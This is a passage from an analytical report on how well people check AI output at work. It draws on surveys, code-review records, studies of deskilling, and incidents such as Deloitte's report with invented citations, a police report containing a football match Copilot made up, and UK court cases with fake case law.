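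The person named must also be good at checking. In the model by Huang and colleagues, if the institution doubled the weak checker's personal loss from each failure, from 6 to 12, the formulas imply that this worker would start checking but would catch only about 13% of the AI's errors. The institution's payoff would rise from 4.9 to about 5.6, still less than the 6.75 it got when this worker did the task by hand. The worker would return to working by hand only if the personal loss from each failure reached about 25.

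More serious consequences for mistakes also give people more reason to hide them, an effect the model leaves out. In a short experiment, the researchers usually know the right answer, so participants have little chance to cover up an error. In a company, the person named as accountable may be the only one who knows that a figure is wrong.

Some firms give an AI agent a name and a place on the organisation chart. State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026) reports that a large experiment found this harms accountability and quality. This is a marketing site's summary, so it is weak evidence, but the concern is plausible because an AI agent can't bear the consequences of a decision as an employee can.

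For the market-entry memo, the company could name the finance reviewer as the person who must explain the €400 million figure. She would then have a reason to trace it to its source, and might discover that it includes restaurant equipment. She would also need access to the source, time to read it and the authority to hold back the memo. Without these, naming her would decide in advance whom to blame without making the mistake easier to catch.

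## Surveys, usage records and studies of skill loss at work

Surveys and company records cover people doing their ordinary jobs, with deadlines and colleagues who may check their work. Few of these sources show whether the AI's output was right, so they are better evidence of how much people check it than of how much harm results when they don't.

### What workers say about their own thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked each person for three examples of tasks they had done with AI, and analysed 936 examples in total. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated their confidence, from 1 to 5, in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to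 do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. With their other answers held constant, each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halved the odds. Someone with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking would have a 43% chance with one more point of confidence in the AI, or a 66% chance with one more point of self-confidence. Confidence in evaluating the output had a similar effect to self-confidence.

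People's general trust in AI made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for how confident people were in it on the particular task. A company that wants to know where staff are checking less should therefore ask about specific tasks, since it may learn little from asking about attitudes to AI.

These correlations don't show that confident people were wrong to think less. Someone who asks an AI to fix the grammar in an email has good reason to be confident in it and little reason to study the result. People may also have become confident because they checked the AI's earlier answers and found them correct. The survey didn't measure whether the output was right, so it can't separate appropriate reliance from unchecked reliance.

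Participants said AI made most kinds of thinking easier, but it helped less often with evaluation. AI reduced the effort of understanding and organising information in 79% of the relevant examples, but of evaluating and checking quality in only 55%. Evaluation took more effort than it would have without AI in about 16% of examples, compared with 4% for recalling information. Lee and colleagues conclude that people's effort moves from gathering information to verifying it, from solving a problem to fitting the AI's answer into their work, and from doing a task to overseeing it.

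In their written answers, 114 participants said they had compared the output with other sources or their own expertise. A nurse, for instance, checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. When participants explained why they had not thought critically, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 said they had no time. Another 58 had difficulty inspecting the answer, often because they didn't know the subject well enough.

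Eleven people said checking wasn't part of their job. One of them wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left verification to another part of the team. This arrangement can work well if those colleagues do check, but it resembles the case of the invented market-entry memo, where each group could assume another had tested the €400 million figure.

The survey has the usual weakness of self-reports, and it defined critical thinking broadly enough to include rewriting a prompt to get a better image. Participants who said AI saved them effort could have meant that it helped them think, did the thinking for them, or made the task less tiring. The participants were fairly young, with 72% under 35, and the survey left out people who had tried AI and given it up.

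### What senior leaders report

Managers can notice changes in a team that its members miss. In a 2026 BCG survey of 70 senior executives, half had already seen deskilling in their organisations. Almost 90% cited relying too much on AI output without challenging it as a symptom of declining capability. More than 50% cited reduced ownership and accountability, 49% cited less diversity of thinking, and 43% cited fewer constructive debates. One leader said that staff blamed the AI when a result was bad.

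These answers match the four effects closely, but they are weak evidence of how common the effects are. With 70 respondents, 49% is about 34 people and 43% is about 30. Even if BCG had chosen the respondents at random from all executives, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. BCG's article doesn't give the wording of the questions. It describes the items as symptoms that leaders "associate with capability decline", so some respondents may have reported what they would expect deskilling to look like rather than what they had seen.

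BCG also has a commercial interest in the result, because it advises companies on how to use AI and gains when executives think they need that advice. The article itself recommends six strategies for reducing the problem. This interest doesn't make the figures false.

The executives may have noticed a real change, such as less debate, but attributed it to AI when the cause was a tighter deadline or a smaller team. One leader in the survey said there was less discussion "because everything needs to be done immediately", which could also happen in a company that doesn't use AI.

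### A company that doubled its output of code

Software companies keep unusually good records of how colleagues check each other's work. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before anyone merges the change into the shared code. The system stores each step.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on usage records to follow 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

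| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

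If the falling percentages cover the same period as the growth in volume, people reviewed more code in total, even though they reviewed a smaller share of it. About 1.7 times as many pull requests received a written human comment as before, but about nine times as many received no human review, so much more code reached the product without anyone but its author having a chance to look at it.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The figures therefore don't show that reviewers were careless with AI-written code in particular. The decline in review seems to have come from the volume of work and the company's decision to let automated tools approve some of it.

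### Why steady revert rates don't settle the question

Reverts, which are pull requests that cancel earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers might have needed more of them if fewer human checks had let many more bad changes through. The merge rate also fell, from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because reviewers decide which changes get merged. A reviewer who approved every change would produce a merge rate of 100%, whatever the quality of the changes.

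Reverts are more informative because they happen after review, but someone has to notice a problem before they can undo it. A change that makes the code harder to maintain may cause trouble only years later. Developers also fix many errors with a new change instead of a revert. And the revert rate can hold steady while the number of reverts grows. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times as AI use increased, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

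The researchers therefore also looked for follow-up repairs. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same codebase than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so AI users seem to have been busier in general. Pull requests that fixed bugs did grow faster than those that added features (2.6 times against 2.1), but the records don't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

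Together, these findings are fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Automated reviewers may be catching what people used to catch, AI-written code may have few serious errors, or there may be errors that nobody has found yet. In the model by Huang and colleagues, too, less checking does not necessarily lead to worse work.

The gain in output is also less certain than the doubling suggests. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5 by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, although the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The tools were not assigned at random. The company also placed no limit on spending on them, so other firms may gain less.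 The number of pull requests also doesn't measure how useful the code was.

The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes for careful human review, and those reviews did not get faster. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the rise in volume, and at least 73 hours in 2026. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review as well as how much they produce, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

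### Review in open-source projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, which publish their code and reviews. About 80% of merged pull requests without detectable AI use received a human review, the same as in early 2024. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific AI users probably caused most of it.

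By June 2026, the number of review comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention. But the median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers could have written as many comments in total as before. The other pull requests probably include a lot of undetected AI use, since the researchers could find traces of it in only 17% of all pull requests.

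Accounts that submitted at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, a volume the researchers associate with automation, had the lowest review rates. In early 2024, humans reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests. The rate later dropped below 30% across the full sample, but only to a typical 40% in projects that were active throughout.

Other studies of open-source code reach different conclusions about how closely people review AI-assisted work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Reviewers approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes made without AI. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests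 from four of five AI agents drew more comments than those from people, even though projects merged the agents' pull requests faster on average. The agents may have had simpler tasks, which would explain the speed but not the extra comments.

All these records show whether someone left a comment or clicked to approve, but not how carefully they read the change. A reviewer can read a change closely and have no comments, or approve it without reading it.

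### Whether people question the AI in conversation

Chat records can show whether users challenge an answer before accepting it. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used AI models to label about 27,000 conversations recorded on a free public chat service between May 2023 and July 2025. They use "AI fluency" to mean a user's skill at working with AI.

Most of the skilled users refined their requests and pushed back on weak answers, while the least skilled tended to accept whatever the AI gave them. The labelling models flagged signs of failure in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. The skilled users attempted harder tasks, and their failures were usually visible in the conversation, for example because the user complained about an answer. Among the least skilled users, 86% of the failures were invisible: the conversation seemed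 to end well, but the AI had missed what the user needed.

This result follows partly from the definitions, because users were labelled skilled if they questioned answers, and questioning an answer makes a failure more likely to be visible. The figures also imply that about 26% of the most skilled users' conversations contained an invisible failure, compared with about 21% of the least skilled users', if we include conversations that also contained a visible one. The difficulty of the skilled users' tasks may explain this.

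The transcripts can't show what happened outside the chat. A user who accepts an answer might then spend an hour checking it against company accounts. The service was also open to anyone, so its users are not a sample of employees. Potts and Sudhof's work is evidence that people behave very differently with the same tool, but it is weaker evidence of how many office workers check the answers they use.

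### Workslop and how BetterUp estimated its cost

When employees don't check AI output, their colleagues may have to. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that researchers at BetterUp, which sells leadership coaching, and Stanford's Social Media Lab coined the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance". Examples include long reports and smart-looking slides that leave the recipient to work out what the sender meant or whether the contents are true.

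BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports on a survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States from August and September 2025. The survey found that 40% had received workslop in the previous month and each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee, and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

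These two costs fit together only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop:

10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12 months = about $8.9 million

If this cost applied to every employee, the total would be about $22 million. The $9 million is a projection from what people remembered about the previous month, and no company found it in its accounts. The summary at the top of *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (Herrera, 2026) gives $9 million a year as the cost to companies that went all-in on AI, without mentioning the size of company the estimate was for.

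The respondents' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. At an assumed labour cost of $50 an hour, $186 pays for 3.7 hours, or about two incidents a month. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Two incidents would make up 15.4% only if someone received about 13 pieces of work a month. Respondents may have counted an incident only when they had to fix something, and ignored or deleted the rest.

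Recipients also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, so some of what they called workslop may have been bad writing done without it. The cost estimate doesn't subtract the time people would have spent on colleagues' poor work even if nobody had used AI, or the time AI saved the senders.

The second omission matters because workslop can save a company time overall even when it takes up the recipient's time. Suppose an analyst saves three hours by sending an unchecked report, and a colleague spends two hours repairing it. The company gains an hour, but it would lose one if two colleagues each spent two hours on the report. A survey can therefore measure the net effect only if it covers both the time senders save and the time recipients lose.

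Fortune (2025) reports that about half of respondents also thought less of the sender's creativity, ability or reliability, which fits the experiments on how people judge colleagues who use AI. According to The Decoder, 40% of workslop comes from coworkers and 18% is sent by staff to their managers.

BetterUp has a direct interest in these findings. Its infographic follows an account of the survey with an advertisement for a platform that the company says turns AI investments into "real performance gains". The survey is reasonable evidence that many office workers have received AI-generated work they found useless, but poor evidence of what that costs.

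### Skills that people lose or never learn

Someone who checks AI output today may be less able to do so in five years if AI has done most of the work in between. Deskilling means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work. Bainbridge described the problem in 1983. As Lee and colleagues summarise her argument, automation takes over routine tasks and leaves people to handle the exceptions without the practice those tasks gave them.

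Skill loss matters most when people still need the skill to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose relying on AI slowly reduced the verification reliability of the strong checker in the model by Huang and colleagues from 1 to 0.3. With the 65% accurate AI, the institution's payoff would drop from 8.5 to about 6.25, below the 6.75 it got when this worker did the task by hand. The institution would end up worse off despite its initial gain, and by then the worker might also be worse at doing the task by hand.

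A 2026 article in the *Academy of Management Review* applies the argument to managers. Lindebaum, Balasubramanian and colleagues are concerned with managerial phronesis, the practical wisdom managers build up through experience, reflection and dealing with people. According to a summary by the University of Bath, they expect managers under heavy time pressure to use AI as a shortcut, to stop asking questions and looking for other views, and so to learn less from each problem.

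The researchers also describe how AI could improve a manager's judgement. AI systems often can't explain their answers properly, so a manager who must justify a decision to others has to fill in the missing reasons herself, and may think harder about the decision as a result. The researchers expect this to happen mainly when managers know they will be accountable.

The article presents a theory and doesn't test these predictions. The prediction about time pressure fits what workers told Lee and colleagues. One sales representative said he used AI to reach his daily quota and had little time to consider the results. The prediction about accountability is less certain, since early experiments with pilots gave mixed results on whether accountability makes people check more. It also depends on managers noticing that an explanation is incomplete. A fluent AI answer usually comes with reasons,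 and a busy manager could repeat them to the board without noticing that anything is missing.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments on developers who were learning a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and that it didn't make them significantly more efficient on average. Developers need to read and debug code to check what AI writes, so people who learn with AI may end up less able to supervise it.

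The researchers assigned AI use at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from weaker programmers choosing to use it. But the developers were learning something new, so the experiments don't show that experienced programmers forget what they already know. They also don't show that the learners would still be behind after a year in the job.

In BCG's survey, 53% of the leaders cited slower development of junior employees, who used to learn by doing research and first drafts, as a concern. Analysts who build market estimates by hand learn that a category such as kitchen appliances may include restaurant equipment, but those who have only edited AI estimates may not think to check. Senior staff could catch such mistakes at first, but they will eventually retire.

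Thirteen participants in the survey by Lee and colleagues said they examined AI's answers to improve their own skills. One studied the AI's corrections to his emails and later found that his writing needed fewer of them. A controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues found no penalty when developers had to extend code that others had written with AI. Losing a skill may not matter if nobody needs it again, as with much of the arithmetic people now leave to calculators.

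### How a company could measure skill loss

To detect deskilling, a company would have to test people without the AI, because the quality of AI-assisted work may keep improving while their own skills decline. For example, it could ask analysts to estimate the size of a market by hand before they get an AI assistant and again a year later, and compare their results with those of analysts who don't have it yet. The comparison is needed to separate the effect of the AI from other changes over the year, such as more experience or a heavier workload. The company could also test how well the analysts find errors in an AI-written report, because people might get worse at doing a task while remaining good at checking it.

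Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Independent experts choose a piece of work and call in the team behind it at short notice. Without using AI, the team must explain how it works and why they made the main choices. At least one person has to understand each important part. If nobody does, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until someone can explain it.

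The proposed test is for companies that develop advanced AI, where some researchers already say they have lost touch with the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who said he barely looked at raw code anymore. The test could also work for a market-entry memo. A team that couldn't say where the memo's €400 million figure came from would fail within minutes.

A company wouldn't need to audit everything to discover a widespread problem. If a share *f* of its projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is:

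chance of finding a failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one project that fails, a company needs 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. These figures hold only if the audits always recognise poor understanding. Nobody has yet tried the audits at a leading AI company, and they would take up the time of the experts who are best at reviewing the work itself.

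Some employers are trying to prevent skill loss before measuring it. BCG reports that junior staff at Shell must define a problem and produce a first analysis before using AI to improve the analysis. It says they ask better questions and become independent sooner, but gives no figures and does not compare them with juniors who used AI from the start. On the first Friday of each month, an Indian bank holds a session of case studies and design exercises without AI. BCG gives no results for these sessions, which provide little practice compared with the AI-assisted work staff do in between.

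## Cases in which unchecked AI output reached the world

Some AI errors get past everyone in an organisation until an outsider finds them. When the discovery leads to an inspection, a court judgment or the release of letters, the public can see who used the AI, who reviewed its output and what they missed. Surveys and usage records seldom give this much detail.

### Books that nobody had written

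In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that enforces conditions on people receiving unemployment benefits. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had written neither. The report cited one of them on five pages, according to correspondence that the department released under freedom of information law. It also cited a journal article, attributed to another scholar, that seems not to exist.

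Deloitte explained the errors in a letter to Australia's Department of Finance. With the client's agreement, its team had used a ChatGPT-based system to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, the team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, to prepare the report for publication. It gave these tools a list of sources and the draft footnotes, and used them to complete and format the citations. It also used them to shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte concluded that the tools had introduced errors into the citations, and a later review found errors in the court summary too.

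People may have checked the footnotes less closely than the findings because formatting them looks like clerical work. But a language model can invent a plausible title to fill a gap in a citation. Crawford had published blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books, so the citations may have looked right even to someone who knew her work.

Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to review AI output against source materials. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. They can't have checked every citation against its source, because some of the cited books were invented.

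Seven weeks after the date on the report, a journalist passed an academic's concerns to the department. Fortune (2025) names Chris Rudge as the researcher who found the errors. One error was harder to spot than an invented book because the report cited a real article, by Terry Carney, though under the wrong title. The report used it to support a point about software design, but according to the journalist, the article argued against excessive conditions on benefits. A search of the journal would have found an article by Carney, so a reviewer would have had to read it to notice that it didn't support the point.

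The department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. The department complained that the report fell short of professional standards and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. They also disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed after the errors came to light. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its client knew the "nature and cause" of the errors, but the client replied that nobody had told it AI was the cause.

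Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the whole report. The corrected version, dated 26 September, removed invented quotations attributed to a federal judge and added a note about the use of AI. In its covering letter, Deloitte described this note as recording the code-analysis system the client had approved, and mentioned no similar note about the tools used on the citations. The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists a further corrected version in February 2026.

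Deloitte maintains that the citation errors did not affect its findings. That is plausible, because the team formatted the citations after finishing the analysis. But the assurance comes from the firm that missed the errors the first time, and the department warned that these errors could also undermine the credibility of the analysis.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, a group that advises Birmingham City Council on safety at public events decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. The group relied mainly on advice from West Midlands Police. The police's report to the group said that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham United in November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match.

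Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, examined about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews for *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. One interviewee said that the false record came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The timeline below combines Cooke's findings with those of the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

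| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | Police officers brief the safety group in person |
| 10 October | A commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The group decides to exclude Maccabi supporters |
| 24 October | The group receives the written report with the invented West Ham match |
| 1 December | The chief constable tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" |
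| 6 January 2026 | He tells them that it came from a Google search and that the force does not use AI |
| 12 January | He writes to MPs to say that it came from Copilot |

The invented match can't have caused the ban, because it first appeared in the written report eight days after the ban. Accounts of the case often miss this. For example, the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), in a summary labelled on the page as AI-generated, states that false information in the report led to the ban.

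However, other AI output may have influenced the decision. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that some information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. Officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies at the meeting on 16 October, but Cooke thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban. Neither he nor the committee identified exactly which claims in the letter came from AI.

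People introduced errors too. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. The report stated that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". The Dutch police told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 when discussing a match in Paris. Nobody could establish what they had originally said, because the West Midlands officer who spoke to them had thrown away his handwritten notes.

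Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, had affected the force's view of Maccabi supporters. Officers may therefore have had little reason to question AI output that supported their recommendation. The Birmingham police had already reached a view, and the group had already acted on it, before the invented match appeared, whereas in the invented market-entry memo the AI's figure came first and people then supported it.

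Anyone who prepared, approved or reviewed the report could have looked up whether Maccabi had played West Ham. The force had an intelligence unit to validate such material, but some of the report never went through the unit, and the commander in charge of intelligence did not help prepare it. Someone at the most senior level of the force approved the report. The group's chair had asked for "robust" information, but the committee found that the group did not challenge the evidence enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were on public record.

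The Sunday Times reported in November that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of the force's account, and MPs then questioned the chief constable about the West Ham match. He had five weeks between his two appearances to find out where the force's information about the match had come from. Staff had used Copilot without authorisation and did not tell him at first, but others in the force knew about this by his second appearance. The committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

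The home secretary said she no longer had confidence in the police chief (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*, 2026), and he retired within days. The force apologised and suspended its use of Copilot. In August 2026, the IOPC (2026), the police misconduct watchdog for England and Wales, announced it was investigating the retired chief, three serving officers and a member of staff. It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

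### Court cases that nobody could find

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two sets of lawyers who had relied on invented case law. The clearer example of unchecked AI use is Hamad Al-Haroun's claim against Qatar National Bank. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error*, Al-Haroun had done some of his own legal research with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking that the cases were genuine. Of the 45 cases cited in the documents, 18 did not exist, and some of the others did not support the points they were cited for. The judge handling the claim noticed the problem.

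People usually pay a solicitor to catch their mistakes about the law. Here the solicitor relied on research that the client had trusted an AI to do, so it went to court without anyone looking up the cases it cited.

In Frederick Ayinde's housing claim against Haringey council, a junior barrister's written argument cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers could not find them and asked for an explanation, the law centre that had hired the barrister dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The barrister denied using AI. The High Court rejected her account, but did not establish whether the citations came from an AI tool or she had included fake cases deliberately. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, had already pointed out that there was no accepted explanation of where the citations came from. The case is therefore firm evidence that lawyers failed to check their sources,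 but weaker evidence that they relied on AI.

In litigation, the other side gains from finding a mistake, so the council's lawyers had every reason to look up each case. Most office work lacks this safeguard. For example, nobody reading a market-entry memo is paid to prove it wrong.

The first judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's wasted costs. The High Court referred the barrister and the solicitors in both claims to their regulators. It decided not to start proceedings for contempt of court, which can lead to prison, although it found the barrister's conduct serious enough to justify them. It found that the conduct of Al-Haroun's solicitor did not meet that threshold.

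### What the database of court cases can count

Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about content that generative AI made up. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal software. The total had tripled since the end of December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions, about 90% of them issued that year.

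Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court has issued a decision about it. Most of the cases involve fake citations, but some involve other invented material. According to Charlotin's own description, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, likewise notes that it lists lawyers who were caught and leaves out those who merely used AI.

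Some entries also rest on an inference that AI was involved. In one entry from May 2026, a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 over a single invented case and ordered further training. The AI tool column reads only "implied".

The database can't tell us how often AI errors reach the courts, because the number of entries depends on several things at once:

entries = filings prepared with AI × share with invented content × share that someone notices × share that a judge writes about

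Suppose lawyers prepare a million filings with AI and 1% contain something invented. If opponents or judges notice a tenth of those, and judges write about half of what is noticed, the database gains 500 entries. If people become more alert and notice three tenths, it gains 1,500, though lawyers are no more careless. Some of the real increase may come from greater alertness, since publicity about earlier cases gives opponents a reason to check. Greater use of AI would also add entries. The number of new entries could even fall while the problem got worse, if judges grew tired of writing about it.

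UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialist legal research tools gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though these tools search legal documents before answering. That suggests how often lawyers need to catch an error, but not how often they fail to. It also means that a lawyer can't safely use a specialist tool as the only check on a chatbot.

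Researchers could estimate the share of filings with invented cases by checking every citation in a random sample. Charlotin has developed an automated checker that could reduce the work. Such a study would count errors that nobody had noticed, but would miss those that lawyers caught before filing.

Errors that someone catches in time almost never become public. We know that Deloitte's staff corrected some AI errors before publication only because they missed others and the firm had to explain why. Many other reports may have contained similar errors that reviewers caught. We therefore can't tell from the documented failures whether Deloitte's review was unusually poor or a normal one that missed an unusually visible mistake.

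The cases that become public probably also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. An outsider can show in minutes that a book, football match or court ruling doesn't exist. An inflated market estimate is much harder to expose, because competent analysts can disagree about what to include. Companies that learn only from published failures may therefore put too much effort into catching fake references and too little into testing assumptions.

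### Who answered for the errors

The table compares what happened to the people and organisations involved.

| | Deloitte | West Midlands Police | Ayinde and Al-Haroun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who used the AI | Name not public, no known penalty | Staff member under investigation | Al-Haroun accepted responsibility; Ayinde's barrister, who denied using AI, paid costs and faced her regulator |
| People who approved or relied on the work | No known penalty | Chief constable retired; he and three officers under investigation | Solicitors faced their regulator |
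| Organisation | Refunded part of its fee and reissued the report | Apologised and suspended Copilot | Ayinde's law centre paid costs |
| AI vendor | No known consequence | No known consequence | No known consequence |

Much of the difference comes from who had the power to act. The Australian department had a contract with Deloitte, so it could demand money from the firm but could not discipline the firm's staff. Courts can sanction the lawyers who appear before them. The police watchdog investigates individual conduct, so its announcement describes separate allegations against each person.

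According to the IOPC, the staff member allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. A senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the report may have failed to ensure that it was accurate, and the former chief constable may have failed to ensure that it was properly scrutinised. If the IOPC upholds all three allegations, it will have treated finding, writing and approving a false claim as separate failures, with each person responsible for their own.

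These cases only partly fit Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator takes the blame. In Birmingham, the most senior officer lost his job before anyone reached a conclusion about the person who ran the search. The people who came under scrutiny also had more control than Elish's operators, because they could have looked up a fixture or a court case. But, as her idea would predict, the vendors faced no known consequences in any of the cases.

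There are reasonable grounds for leaving the vendors out, since neither OpenAI nor Microsoft decided to put unchecked text into a report or was a party to the court proceedings. The line between vendor and user is less clear for Deloitte, which built one of the tools its staff used, MyAssist, on OpenAI's models. Vendors can still affect how often users have to catch an error, and may have less reason to make errors rarer or easier to see if the blame always falls on the user.

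Organisations can also put their staff at risk if they don't make sure staff understand the rules for using AI. In October 2026, the IOPC warned police chiefs that officers could commit misconduct without realising it if their force's AI policy was unclear or out of date. It was running two independent investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI. In one, a Derbyshire detective allegedly used Copilot to make policy decisions, assess risk and justify their decisions. The force had authorised Copilot for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that nobody entered operational or personal data.

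### Rules that require a person to answer

Lawyers in England had a duty not to mislead the court long before chatbots existed. The High Court's judgment made clear that, under this duty, anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025), a statement from the firm that represented Ayinde's law centre free of charge, accepts this. The duty to check also applies to lawyers who rely on AI research by someone else, so Al-Haroun's solicitor could not defend himself by saying that his client had used the tool.

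The duty also applies to the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers. 11KBW (2025), a set of barristers' chambers, expects courts to be less forgiving of organisations that have not given their lawyers adequate guidance and training. Deloitte's experience suggests that guidance and training will not be enough on their own, since its staff had been trained on exactly this risk.

Some courts have written the duty to check citations into their rules. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 US rule change that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement matters because a real case or article can still be misused, as Carney's was.

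Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that screen job applicants or help decide whom to dismiss. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

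Awareness may not change behaviour much. Skitka's students knew that their monitoring aid could be wrong and still followed many of its errors. Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important because working in pairs did not protect the crews in the flight-simulation experiment.

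The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Even then, they would probably not cover cases like these three. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some work by police and judges, but not a consultancy's footnotes or a lawyer's own research, and probably not a general search about a football club.

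In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone, according to CBS News. Such a ban guarantees that a person takes part in the decision, which gives the employee someone to question and appeal to, but it does not by itself guarantee that the person examines the evidence. A manager who spends ten seconds approving an AI's recommendation has taken part in some sense, so the protection depends on how much involvement the law and the courts require. All three organisations here would have met a rule requiring only that a human make the final decision.

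### Whether a sign-off means a real review

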